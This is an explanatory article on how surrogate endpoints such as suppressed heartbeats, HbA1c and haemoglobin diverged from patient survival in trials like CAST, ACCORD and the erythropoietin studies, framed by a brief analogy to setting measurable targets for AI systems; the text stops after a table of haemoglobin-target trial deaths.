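# When Survival and Biomarker Targets Diverged from Patient Welfare: Medicine's Experience and Its Lessons for AI Goals

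## How doctors measure whether a treatment helps

Doctors, drug regulators and hospitals want treatments to improve patients' welfare, but that improvement is slow to appear and hard to quantify, so they often judge treatments by something easier to measure, such as a laboratory value, a scan, or whether the patient is alive on a set date. These measures are usually a reasonable guide, but in a number of well-documented cases a treatment improved the measure while patients died sooner, had a worse quality of life or lost a say in their own care. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar difficulty when they want a system to serve human wellbeing but have to give it a measurable target.

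### Why trials assign treatment by chance

If patients who take a new drug live longer than those who do not, the drug may be the reason, or healthier patients may have been more likely to get it. *Sensible Introduction of MR-Guided Radiotherapy*, which calls for proper trials of a new cancer technique, notes that people with access to an innovative treatment tend to be fitter and better educated, with fewer other illnesses and healthier habits. Statisticians can adjust only for the differences that somebody recorded.

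A randomised controlled trial gets round this by letting chance decide who receives the treatment. The main reason for doing so, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the standard guide to reporting such trials, is that random assignment balances the groups on the factors that affect a patient's prospects, including unknown ones. The balance is never perfect, but investigators can use probability theory to calculate how large a difference chance alone would be likely to produce. The method works only if the person enrolling patients cannot foresee the next assignment, because a doctor who could foresee it might steer sicker patients into one group, perhaps without noticing.

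Observational studies and a placebo-controlled trial gave opposite results on whether hormone therapy after the menopause protects against heart disease. By 1998 a pooled analysis of observational studies had found about a third less coronary heart disease among women taking combined oestrogen and progestin, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*. Then the Women's Health Initiative, a trial in more than 16,000 women, compared the combination with a placebo. After about five years, the rate of coronary heart disease was 29% higher in the hormone group than in the placebo group, and the rate of stroke was 41% higher.

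The trial did not show that hormones are bad for every woman. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a later review, notes that the added risks were small in absolute terms, that deaths from all causes did not change, and that a separate group taking oestrogen alone had no significant increase in coronary disease. Most participants also started treatment long after the menopause, so their age, rather than hidden differences in health, may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier studies. *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* acknowledges that observational studies sometimes reach the same answer as trials, but it is hard to know which ones do without running a trial.

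### Reading a result

Trial reports mainly express a treatment's effect as a risk difference or a hazard ratio. The risk difference is the share of patients in one group who had an event over a stated period, minus the share in the other group. If 10% of untreated patients and 8% of treated patients die within a year, the risk difference is two percentage points. The hazard ratio is the rate of an event in the treated group divided by the rate in the other group, counting at each moment only the patients who have not yet had the event. A hazard ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means a higher event rate with treatment.

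The two measures can give very different impressions of the same drug. In *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, Dumas and Stensrud (2025) imagine a breast cancer trial that tracks recurrence or death. Each year, 2.5% of the untreated patients with no other illness who are still alive and recurrence-free have a recurrence or die, compared with 7.5% of those with another illness. The drug halves both rates. In the healthier group, 0.975⁵, or 88.1%, of untreated patients are alive and recurrence-free after five years, and the other figures are calculated the same way.

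| Patients | Event-free at five years, untreated | Event-free at five years, treated | Risk difference | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other illness | 88.1% | 93.9% | 5.8 points | 0.5 |
| Another illness | 67.7% | 82.6% | 14.9 points | 0.5 |

The treatment halves the rate in both groups, but doctors would have to treat about 17 of the healthier patients to prevent one event by the fifth year, compared with about 7 of the sicker patients. This is why Hopewell and colleagues ask for both absolute and relative figures whenever the outcome is a yes or a no.

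A hazard ratio of 0.5 also does not mean half the risk. Over five years the drug cuts the sicker patients' risk from 32.3% to 17.4%, to a little more than half its original level. The hazard ratio and the ratio of risks are nearly equal when events are rare, but differ more as events accumulate. More fundamentally, Dumas and Stensrud object that frail patients drop out of the count sooner in the untreated group, so the hazard ratio eventually compares two groups of survivors who are no longer alike, and some of the benefit of random assignment is lost. They prefer to report survival at fixed times. Other statisticians defend the hazard ratio as a fair summary, and it remains the usual measure in cancer and heart trials.

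A result also comes with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For coronary disease in the hormone trial, the hazard ratio was 1.29, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.63. The whole interval is above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the harm could be anywhere from trivial to serious. *Current COVID-19 treatments* gives figures from the British RECOVERY trial of hydroxychloroquine in hospital patients with COVID-19. Within 28 days, 27.0% of patients on the drug died, against 25.0% on usual care, a ratio of 1.09 with an interval from 0.97 to 1.23. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not establish that the drug caused any deaths, but the result made a large reduction in deaths very unlikely.

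### What a trial counts

An endpoint is the precisely defined variable that investigators compare between the groups. The standard vocabulary comes from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), written by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It defines a clinical outcome as one that reflects how a person "feels, functions or survives". A clinical endpoint is a trial outcome that records one of these directly, such as pain, the ability to walk, a stroke or death.

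Overall survival, the time from entering a trial until death from any cause, is the clinical endpoint least open to dispute. Ellenberg (1993) observed in *Surrogate endpoints* that every outcome other than death carries some measurement error. Overall survival also captures deaths that the treatment itself causes. A drug that prevents cancer deaths but causes as many deaths from heart failure would show no benefit in overall survival, though it would look successful if only cancer deaths were counted.

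A biomarker is a measured sign of a bodily process, such as blood sugar or the size of a tumour on a scan. It may be closely linked to a disease, but it does not directly measure how a patient feels, functions or survives. When researchers use a biomarker in place of a clinical endpoint they expect it to predict, it is called a surrogate endpoint.

Measuring a biomarker such as blood pressure, instead of counting strokes, can make a trial faster, smaller and cheaper. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 trials of blood pressure treatment with 344,716 participants, 4.0% of whom had a stroke over a median of just above four years. A trial that counts strokes must therefore enrol thousands of patients and follow them for years to collect enough events to compare. But a nurse can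 measure every participant's blood pressure within weeks of the first dose. Ellenberg notes that survival can also be hard to compare between the original groups in a cancer trial, because patients whose disease returns often go on to other treatments.

Surrogate endpoints are therefore common. Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA based 45% of new drug approvals on a surrogate endpoint, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*. Estimates of the share of trials with a surrogate endpoint as their main outcome range from 20% to 78%, depending on the disease and the definition (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*). The FDA accepts some surrogate endpoints as validated, meaning that clinical data strongly support their use to predict benefit. It accepts others as only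 "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. These can support accelerated approval for a serious disease, with further trials afterwards to confirm the benefit.

Trials that use surrogate endpoints can be smaller and shorter, but this makes them less likely to catch harms that are rare or slow to appear, as Manyara and colleagues stress. There is also some evidence that they overstate benefit. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison in which they did so by more than 40% relative to trials that measured outcomes that matter to patients. The confidence interval ran from 5% to about 100%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

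### Blood pressure as a success

Surrogate endpoints can still be worth using, and blood pressure is the best example. Ellenberg points out that lowering it improves neither physical functioning nor any other part of quality of life. Lowering it matters only because it predicts better health later, and the evidence for that link is about as strong as any in medicine.

Adler and colleagues used the individual records of trial participants, not only each trial's published averages. They found that lowering systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) by 5 millimetres of mercury cut major cardiovascular events by about 10%. Strokes and heart failure each fell by 13%, and deaths from cardiovascular disease fell by 5%. The proportional benefit was much the same in people with and without earlier heart disease or stroke, and at starting pressures from below 120 to above 170. The most useful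 finding was that trials that lowered pressure further prevented proportionately more events. This is much stronger evidence than a link between high blood pressure and strokes, which would leave open whether lowering the pressure with a drug helps. The pattern also held across drugs that work in different ways, so the benefit does not seem to be specific to one of them.

Even here, the number is not enough to decide how to treat a given patient. The analysis did not examine harms, and it excluded people known to have heart failure. Adler and colleagues say that doctors deciding whether to treat should also consider the patient's overall risk, possible side effects, cost and the patient's own preferences. They advise doctors to explain the treatment to patients as a way to reduce cardiovascular risk rather than blood pressure, which is sound advice about surrogate endpoints generally.

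### Two gaps

Between a good laboratory result and a patient who is better off there are two places where things can go wrong.

A treatment may improve a biomarker without improving survival, or may even shorten survival, because drugs have more than one effect. Ellenberg gives the example of diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen used to treat prostate cancer. In trials between 1960 and 1975, high doses shrank tumours and delayed the disease better than a low dose or a placebo, but men on the low dose or placebo lived longer, almost certainly because the drug is toxic to the heart. Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack also increased deaths. A treatment can also help patients without changing the biomarker. In chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, interferon gamma protected patients from serious infections but did not change the laboratory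 markers that were supposed to explain its effect, so a trial that relied on those markers would have rejected an effective drug.

The second gap is between survival and patient welfare, meaning how well a patient's life goes for them, including its length, their comfort and abilities, and how well it fits their own wishes. Overall survival counts a day at home and a day unconscious on a ventilator equally. Other clinical endpoints measure some of what it misses, but investigators have often not used them. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* (Heneghan, Goldacre and Mahtani, 2017) reports that by 2010 only 16% of cardiovascular trials gave results on quality of life, three times the share in 1997. When people with dementia, their carers and clinicians set research priorities, they asked for outcomes that included independence and quality of life.

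Pressure to hit a target can widen either gap. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities relied on them for control. More generally, Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. This can happen without cheating, since a drug can shrink a tumour as intended and damage the heart through a different mechanism. It is only a tendency, though. Doctors have aimed to lower blood pressure for decades, and blood pressure is still linked with strokes.

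The first gap, between shrinking tumours and lengthening life, is mostly a question of fact. A large enough trial can show whether a drug does both, and people with quite different outlooks should be able to accept the result, though it may hold only for certain patients, doses and lengths of follow-up. The second gap also involves a value judgement. Investigators can find out how many survivors walk, work or live in pain, but those findings don't settle how much each of those things should count. Suppose two patients have the same cancer and the same prospects, and a drug adds three months on average but leaves most people too tired to go out. One patient takes it for the extra months, while the other prefers to spend a shorter time outdoors. Both may have understood the trial perfectly, and more data on survival would give neither of them a reason to switch.

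## Heart rhythm drugs that suppressed irregular beats and raised deaths

The best-documented case of a treatment that improved a biomarker but shortened lives comes from cardiology. In the 1980s, American doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. In 1987, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, began comparing three of these drugs with placebos. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, more than doubled the death rate.

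### From extra beats to a treatment

A ventricular premature beat is a heartbeat that starts too early, in one of the heart's lower chambers. People often don't notice these extra beats. In *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an insiders' account, DeMets and Friedman report that earlier studies had linked the beats with a fourfold higher death rate in heart attack survivors.

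In NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), the cardiologist Mike Lauer describes the reasoning that led doctors to this treatment. Extra heartbeats meant a higher risk of sudden death, in which the heart's rhythm breaks down within minutes. Because the drugs suppressed the extra beats, doctors reasoned that they should also prevent sudden deaths.

Good evidence supported both premises, but the conclusion also requires that the extra beats help cause the fatal rhythm, rather than merely marking a heart damaged by the attack, and that the drugs have no other effect harmful enough to cancel the benefit. Studies that counted extra beats and then recorded who died could not settle either point.

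A 1983 systematic review had already found no sign that the drugs reduced death rates, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*. Beta blockers, another type of heart drug, did help patients with these arrhythmias live longer after a heart attack, but Maloney (1989) notes in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that this benefit was apparently unrelated to suppressing extra beats.

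### A placebo group that many doctors thought unethical

Flecainide went on sale in the United States in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The FDA had approved both for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms. By April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other, according to a manufacturers' estimate that Maloney quotes.

Marketing contributed to this. The Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation, reported on FDA documents that a congressional subcommittee released in 1991. An FDA medical officer had called a sales brochure for encainide "totally unbalanced and unacceptable" and wanted it to include more about the drug's capacity to cause dangerous rhythms. The manufacturer, Bristol-Myers, ran the campaign largely unchanged. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, told the subcommittee that the agency had struggled to police the campaign because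 it had approved the use that the company was overemphasising.

Many doctors were so confident in the drugs that they objected to running a trial. NIH's Lauer recalls that many thought CAST would be unethical because giving half the patients a placebo would let some of them die. That objection is serious when a drug is known to save lives, but nobody had shown that these drugs did. Doctors were also giving the same untested treatment to far more people outside the trial than CAST would enrol.

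They might have been less confident if they had known about a small British trial, described in Sensible Medicine's *Publication Bias and Therapeutic Fashion*. In 1980, John Hampton's group in Nottingham tested a similar drug, lorcainide. It suppressed the irregular beats, but 9 of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The group attributed the difference to chance, partly because they had not set out to measure deaths. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large only about 1.5% of the time, which is worrying but not proof in so small a trial. Several journals rejected the paper, the group lost interest, and the results did not appear until 1993.

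### Testing only patients who had responded

CAST enrolled people who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. They had at least six extra beats an hour, few or no symptoms from them, and some loss of the heart's pumping strength. A pilot study of about 500 patients had confirmed that the drugs suppressed extra beats and found no major toxicity.

Every patient first went through an open-label stage, in which doctor and patient both knew which drug was being used. Doctors tried one or more drugs, in random order, looking for one that removed at least 80% of the patient's extra beats. Patients whose extra beats increased, or who could not tolerate the drugs, did not enter the main trial. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered the open-label stage and 1,727 (75%) had responded well enough to continue, according to the investigators' *Preliminary report*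 (1989). The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug that had worked or take a matching placebo.

Every patient in the main trial had already met the surrogate endpoint, suppression of extra beats. If the investigators had admitted everyone, defenders of the drugs could have attributed the deaths to a failure to suppress those beats. The selection probably also favoured the drugs, because the comparison with placebo excluded anyone who died or deteriorated in the first weeks.

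### Planning for benefit and finding harm

Because the investigators expected the drugs to work, their first statistical plan tested only whether the drugs reduced sudden deaths. DeMets and Friedman confirm that this test was one-sided. The investigators reasoned that proving harm was not the trial's main purpose, and that nobody would let it run long enough to prove harm to the usual standard.

An independent monitoring board changed the trial's plan at its first meeting, in March 1987, before any patient had enrolled. It asked for stronger evidence of benefit than the investigators had proposed and recommended a matching boundary for harm, a level of excess deaths at which it would consider stopping the trial. The boundary was advisory, and DeMets and Friedman admit that the board did not expect to need it.

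In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the two groups labelled only X and Y. There were 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The board decided not to find out which group was taking the drugs, because these 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number it expected over the whole trial. The gap was wide enough to cross the boundary for harm, but some clinics had not yet reported all their deaths, and the corrected figures of 10 and 22 would not have crossed it. If the board had stopped the trial that day, the missing reports would have weakened its evidence and given doctors who believed in the drugs grounds to dismiss the result.

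By April 1989 the excess had grown and the board had confirmed the figures. It stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial when only 15% of the expected events had occurred.

### The size of the harm

The final results, after a mean of 10 months, are usually given as 63 deaths among 755 patients on encainide or flecainide and 26 among 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. A table in DeMets and Friedman shows that these counts include patients who were resuscitated after cardiac arrest, 7 in the drug group and 1 in the placebo group. Leaving them out makes the drugs look slightly less dangerous.

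| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo | Risk ratio | Patients treated per extra event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or resuscitated cardiac arrest | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) | 2.4 | 21 |
| Death only | 56 of 755 (7.4%) | 25 of 743 (3.4%) | 2.2 | 25 |
| Death or resuscitated arrest from arrhythmia | 43 of 755 (5.7%) | 16 of 743 (2.2%) | 2.6 | 28 |

The risk ratio is one percentage divided by the other. The number treated per extra event is 100 divided by the difference between the percentages. In the first row the difference is 4.8 percentage points, so the drugs caused about one extra death or cardiac arrest for every 21 patients treated. The 95% confidence interval for the first ratio runs from roughly 1.5 to 3.7, so the exact size of the harm is uncertain, but chance is a very poor explanation for it. Deaths from causes outside the heart were rare in both groups, with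 3 on the drugs and 5 on placebo.

Statisticians call this pattern, in which a treatment improves a marker that predicts good outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse, the surrogate paradox.

Drug company records on more than 3,000 earlier patients had contained no sign of the rise in deaths, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990). One likely reason is that people with damaged hearts sometimes die suddenly even without these drugs. Without a placebo group, a doctor who loses such a patient cannot tell whether the disease or the drug was responsible.

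### Moricizine and the first two weeks

The third drug, moricizine, suppressed extra beats less well, so fewer patients had taken it. When the board stopped the other two drugs, the few results for moricizine slightly favoured it. The investigators continued with it alone in a second trial, CAST-II, and recruited patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains.

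They also corrected a weakness in the first design. Everyone in the original open-label stage had taken an active drug, so when more patients seemed to die than the investigators expected, there was no untreated group for comparison. In CAST-II, they randomly assigned patients to take moricizine or not during the first two weeks.

Within those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it, or about one extra event for every 48 people treated. The board stopped the trial in July 1991. Among patients who went on to long-term treatment, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) quotes the investigators' conclusion that this use of moricizine was "not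 only ineffective but also harmful". The evidence of harm comes almost entirely from the first two weeks, and the original CAST design would have missed it.

### Why the drugs killed patients

When the investigators published their final results on encainide and flecainide in 1991, they wrote that they still did not know how the drugs had raised deaths. Cardiologists now have a plausible explanation, which *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail. Flecainide's main electrical action is to partly block the channels that let sodium into heart muscle cells, which slows the electrical signal that spreads each beat. Muscle that is short of blood already conducts the signal slowly and unevenly. If a drug slows it further, the signal can travel around a damaged patch and return to muscle that has had time to recover, setting it off again.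 This circling, called re-entry, can make the lower chambers beat too fast or too chaotically to pump blood.

Experiments in dogs support the idea. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a review of flecainide's safety, reports that the drug caused dangerous rhythms at ordinary treatment levels in dogs with a temporarily blocked coronary artery. In dogs whose heart attack had healed, it took about twenty times that concentration.

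CAST itself also provides some evidence. In *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues separated patients by whether their heart attack had left a mark called a Q wave on the electrocardiogram. Patients without one often have more surviving muscle that could lose its blood supply again. Among them, 8.7% on the drugs died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 1.0% on placebo. Among patients with a Q wave, the figures were 7.8% and 4.6%. The contrast fits the theory, but the 1.0% represents only about two people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

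If a shortage of blood to the heart makes flecainide lethal, the drug may be safe in people whose hearts have a good supply. Doctors still use it widely for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers, in patients without significant heart damage. Karakasis and colleagues argue that guidelines apply CAST's results too broadly by restricting the drug in almost every form of structural heart disease, and Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025), in *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, agree. But most of their evidence is observational, and doctors may have given flecainide to healthier patients. Karakasis and colleagues call for prospective studies, which follow patients from the start of treatment, to find out whether the restrictions are still justified, while Tsiachris and colleagues want randomised trials.

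### How many people died

Sales of encainide and flecainide fell by about 75% after the announcement, and Bristol-Myers stopped ordinary sales of encainide in 1991. Nobody knows how many patients the drugs had killed by then, and the published estimates differ widely.

At the 1991 congressional hearing, subcommittee chairman Ted Weiss cited a figure of up to 3,000 deaths among people whose irregular rhythms were not life-threatening. The figure came from an informal survey of cardiologists, who could only have guessed which of their patients the drugs had killed. In *Deadly Medicine*, Thomas Moore claimed that antiarrhythmic drugs had killed more than 50,000 people in two years. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year, more than all the Americans killed in action in the Vietnam War.

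If all 200,000 users had faced the extra risk of death found in CAST, about 4 percentage points, the drugs would have killed some 8,000 of them in 10 months. But many users were taking the drugs for other rhythm problems, and their risk may have been quite different. Moore's claim covers antiarrhythmic drugs in general, so it also depends on how dangerous the older ones were, which CAST did not test.

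Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, searched national statistics for extra deaths the drugs may have caused and found no rise in coronary deaths while sales were high. The death rate from coronary disease fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988, when sales of the new drugs were near their peak, and to 103 in 1990. They calculated that 6,000 or more extra deaths a year would have shown up clearly.

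This is good evidence that the arrival of the two new drugs did not cause a wave of deaths on that scale, but it is weaker evidence against Moore's broader claim. Anderson and colleagues also found that total sales of this family of drugs did not grow when encainide and flecainide arrived, which suggests that the new drugs largely replaced older ones. If the older drugs were just as dangerous, they would already have been adding to the national death rate before 1986, and switching patients to the new drugs would not have raised it.

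## Treating blood sugar, haemoglobin and cholesterol to a target

The rhythm drugs in CAST gave patients no benefit to offset the deaths. Treating very high blood sugar or severe anaemia does help patients, so many doctors expected that bringing blood sugar and haemoglobin closer to normal would help more. In large trials, some of the more ambitious targets led to extra deaths or strokes.

### Aiming for normal blood sugar

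Doctors track type 2 diabetes with glycated haemoglobin, or HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin that has sugar attached. It reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months and is usually between 4% and 6% in people without diabetes. In observational studies, each extra percentage point was associated with about 18% more cardiovascular events and 12 to 14% more deaths. Some guidelines therefore recommended near-normal levels for selected patients, although no large trial had shown that lowering HbA1c this far prevented heart attacks or deaths.

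*Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports on the Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes (ACCORD) trial, which compared two blood sugar targets in 10,251 people. Their average age was 62, their median HbA1c was 8.1%, and all had cardiovascular disease or a raised risk of it. Investigators randomly assigned half to intensive treatment, with an HbA1c target below 6.0%, and half to standard treatment, with a target of 7.0 to 7.9%. Doctors could use any approved drugs to reach either target, so the trial tested the targets rather than particular drugs.

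The intensive group reached a median of 6.4% within a year, against 7.5% in the standard group. By the time the trial's monitoring committee intervened, after an average of 3.5 years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died (5.0%), compared with 203 in the standard group (4.0%). The hazard ratio was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46), and about one extra person died for every 95 treated intensively. In February 2008 the investigators moved the intensive group to standard treatment, 17 months ahead of schedule.

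Intensive treatment reduced non-fatal heart attacks from 4.6% to 3.6%, which would have looked like a success on its own, but deaths from cardiovascular causes rose from 1.8% to 2.6%. Strokes barely differed. The trial's main outcome combined all three and was slightly lower with intensive treatment (hazard ratio 0.90, confidence interval 0.78 to 1.04). Some later summaries imply a broader harm. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* (Cummings and Kritchevsky, 2022), for example, states that intensive treatment increased cardiovascular events, although the combined outcome did not rise.

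The interval for deaths only just excludes 1, so chance could explain some of the excess. Gerstein and colleagues also ran 15 tests on secondary outcomes and subgroups, and calculated a 54% probability that at least one would look significant by chance. But they had named death from any cause as an outcome in advance, so they did not single it out after seeing the results.

### Why other trials found no rise in deaths

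Two other large trials tested intensive treatment at about the same time. *Intensive blood glucose control and vascular outcomes*, by Patel, MacMahon and colleagues, reports the international ADVANCE trial, which aimed for an HbA1c of 6.5% or less. *Glucose control and vascular complications in veterans with type 2 diabetes* (2008) reports the Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial (VADT), which studied American military veterans whose diabetes had responded poorly to treatment.

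| Trial | Patients | HbA1c reached, intensive and standard | Follow-up | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 10,251 | 6.4% and 7.5% | 3.5 years | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) |
| ADVANCE | 11,140 | 6.5% and 7.3% | 5 years | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.06) |
| VADT | 1,791 | 6.9% and 8.4% | 5.6 years | 1.07 (0.81 to 1.42) |

VADT was too small to contradict ACCORD, since its confidence interval includes ACCORD's estimate. ADVANCE is harder to reconcile with ACCORD, because its intensive group reached almost the same HbA1c as ACCORD's without extra deaths. New or worsening kidney disease developed in 4.1% of that group, against 5.2% on standard treatment. A low HbA1c is therefore unlikely to be dangerous in itself.

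Glycated haemoglobin had further to fall in ACCORD's intensively treated patients, and it fell quickly, by about 1.4 percentage points in four months. These patients also took more drugs and gained an average of 3.5 kg in three years, compared with 0.4 kg in the standard group. Any of these differences could matter, but the trial was not designed to separate their effects.

Many doctors suspected that the extra deaths in ACCORD's intensive group were caused by hypoglycaemia, blood sugar low enough to cause confusion, collapse or a disturbed heart rhythm. Episodes that needed medical help occurred in 3.1% of that group a year, compared with 1.0% of the standard group. A review, *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, still presents it as the suspected cause. But there is little direct evidence for this. The committee that classified the deaths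 judged only one in each group to be probably related to hypoglycaemia. It could have missed some, because a sudden death at home may leave no record of the person's blood sugar. *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes* reports, however, that among patients who had had a severe episode, yearly mortality was higher in the standard group.

Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, unexpectedly found that the excess deaths in the intensive group occurred among patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7% despite treatment. Patients whose average fell to between 6% and 7% did not seem to be at extra risk. One possible reason is that doctors pursuing a target keep adding drugs for the patients who respond least. Another is that something else about those patients, such as undetected illness or missed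 doses, both kept their blood sugar high and shortened their lives. The analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations, because Riddle and colleagues chose it after the trial and compared patients by how they responded to treatment, which was not randomised.

*Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* argues that intensive treatment reduced deaths in ACCORD once the analysis adjusts for patients who switched treatment. That conclusion depends on modelling assumptions that the original comparison does not need, and it should not outweigh the unadjusted count of deaths.

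Timing may also matter, because early treatment may prevent damage that later treatment cannot undo. In the earlier United Kingdom Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS), which enrolled newly diagnosed patients, intensive treatment reduced damage to small blood vessels. Overweight patients who mainly took the drug metformin had 36% fewer deaths, according to *UKPDS Follow up study* (2008). Timing could explain why UKPDS had better results than ACCORD, but not why ADVANCE did, because ADVANCE's patients had also had diabetes for years.

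The excess in total deaths in ACCORD faded after the intensive treatment stopped. Over a median of nearly nine years from the start of the trial, total deaths no longer differed clearly between the groups, but cardiovascular deaths were still 20% higher in the intensively treated group, according to *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016).

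### A blood-sugar threshold becomes a quality measure

By the time ACCORD reported, American health insurers and doctors were being scored on their patients' blood sugar. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a private body, writes the measures that most US health plans report. O'Connor (2008), in *Towards a Comprehensive Diabetes Quality Measure Set*, a draft paper for a workshop on these measures, recalls that in 1995 the only diabetes measure was the share of patients who had a yearly eye examination. Most plans worked on raising their examination rates and neglected blood sugar and blood pressure, the main causes of diabetic eye disease. O'Connor thinks this probably helps explain why blood sugar control improved so little before 2001.

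NCQA then added measures of blood sugar itself. At first it counted only patients with poor control, above 9%. Later it added the share of adults up to age 75 who were below 7%. Relias Media's *ADA/NCQA issue new diabetes measures* reports that a voluntary programme that recognised doctors for good diabetes care also tightened its threshold from 8% to 7%.

AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality research, held a conference two weeks after NCQA's decision, and the participants disagreed sharply. Supporters of the 7% threshold argued that a measure limited to values above 9% might suggest that 8.9% was good enough. They did not expect any plan to get every patient below 7%, but thought a demanding threshold would still move most patients in the right direction. Opponents replied that the measure ignored a patient's age, other illnesses and existing treatment, and would encourage doctors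 to over-treat people who had little to gain.

The threshold could also reward a smaller benefit over a larger one. A doctor who lowered a patient's result from 7.2% to 6.9% got credit, while one who lowered a patient's from 11% to 8% got none on that measure, though the second patient probably benefited far more. Many participants preferred a continuous score, weighted by how much each patient was expected to benefit.

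ACCORD did not test the 7% threshold directly, because its intensive target was lower. But fewer people died in the group assigned to its standard range of 7.0 to 7.9%, and a doctor who kept every patient in that range would have scored zero on NCQA's measure. O'Connor argued that paying doctors to use a strategy that may harm a substantial minority of patients could rightly be called unethical, since patients will weigh the risks differently.

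Krumholz and Lee (2008), in *Redefining Quality*, argued more generally that quality measures should reward the use of treatments shown to help patients rather than a lower number alone, because a trial tests a particular way of lowering that number. For cholesterol, a measure would record whether patients were taking statins, which prevent heart attacks, as well as their cholesterol level. This is a good rule where such a treatment exists, though it could discourage doctors from making sensible exceptions.

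By January 2010 NCQA had narrowed the measure, applying the 7% threshold only to patients aged 18 to 65 and excluding those with certain serious conditions, including heart disease. Its submission to the National Quality Forum, *HbA1c control for a selected population* (2010), cites the deaths in ACCORD. Clear Impact's *HBD* lists two thresholds for the health-plan measure by 2022, below 8% for adequate control and above 9% for poor control. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, scores doctors on the share of patients above 9%, according to Eyefinity's *Diabetes*, a guide for clinics. Both measures now focus on patients for whom the case for treatment is strongest.

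### Raising haemoglobin in kidney disease

Failing kidneys produce too little erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts bone marrow to make red blood cells. In 1989 the FDA approved a manufactured version, epoetin, which spared many dialysis patients repeated blood transfusions. Patients with higher haemoglobin tended to live longer, and many kidney specialists thought doctors should aim for normal levels.

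Three large trials tested higher targets. The Normal Hematocrit Trial (1998) enrolled dialysis patients with heart disease and set targets for haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells. CHOIR (2006) enrolled patients with kidney disease who were not on dialysis. TREAT (2009) enrolled patients who also had diabetes, and compared a longer-acting drug, darbepoetin, with a placebo. The placebo group received darbepoetin only if their haemoglobin fell below 9 grams per decilitre (g/dl).

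| Trial | Higher target | Comparison | Deaths, higher target | Deaths, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Hematocrit | 42% | 30% | 183 of 618 (29.6%) | 150 of 615 (24.4%) |
| CHOIR | 13.5 g/dl | 11.3 g/dl | 52 of 715 (7.3%) | 36 of 717 (5.0%) |
| TREAT | 13 g/dl | Placebo, with rescue below 9 g/dl | 412 of 2,012 (20.5%) | 395 of 2,026 (19.5%) |

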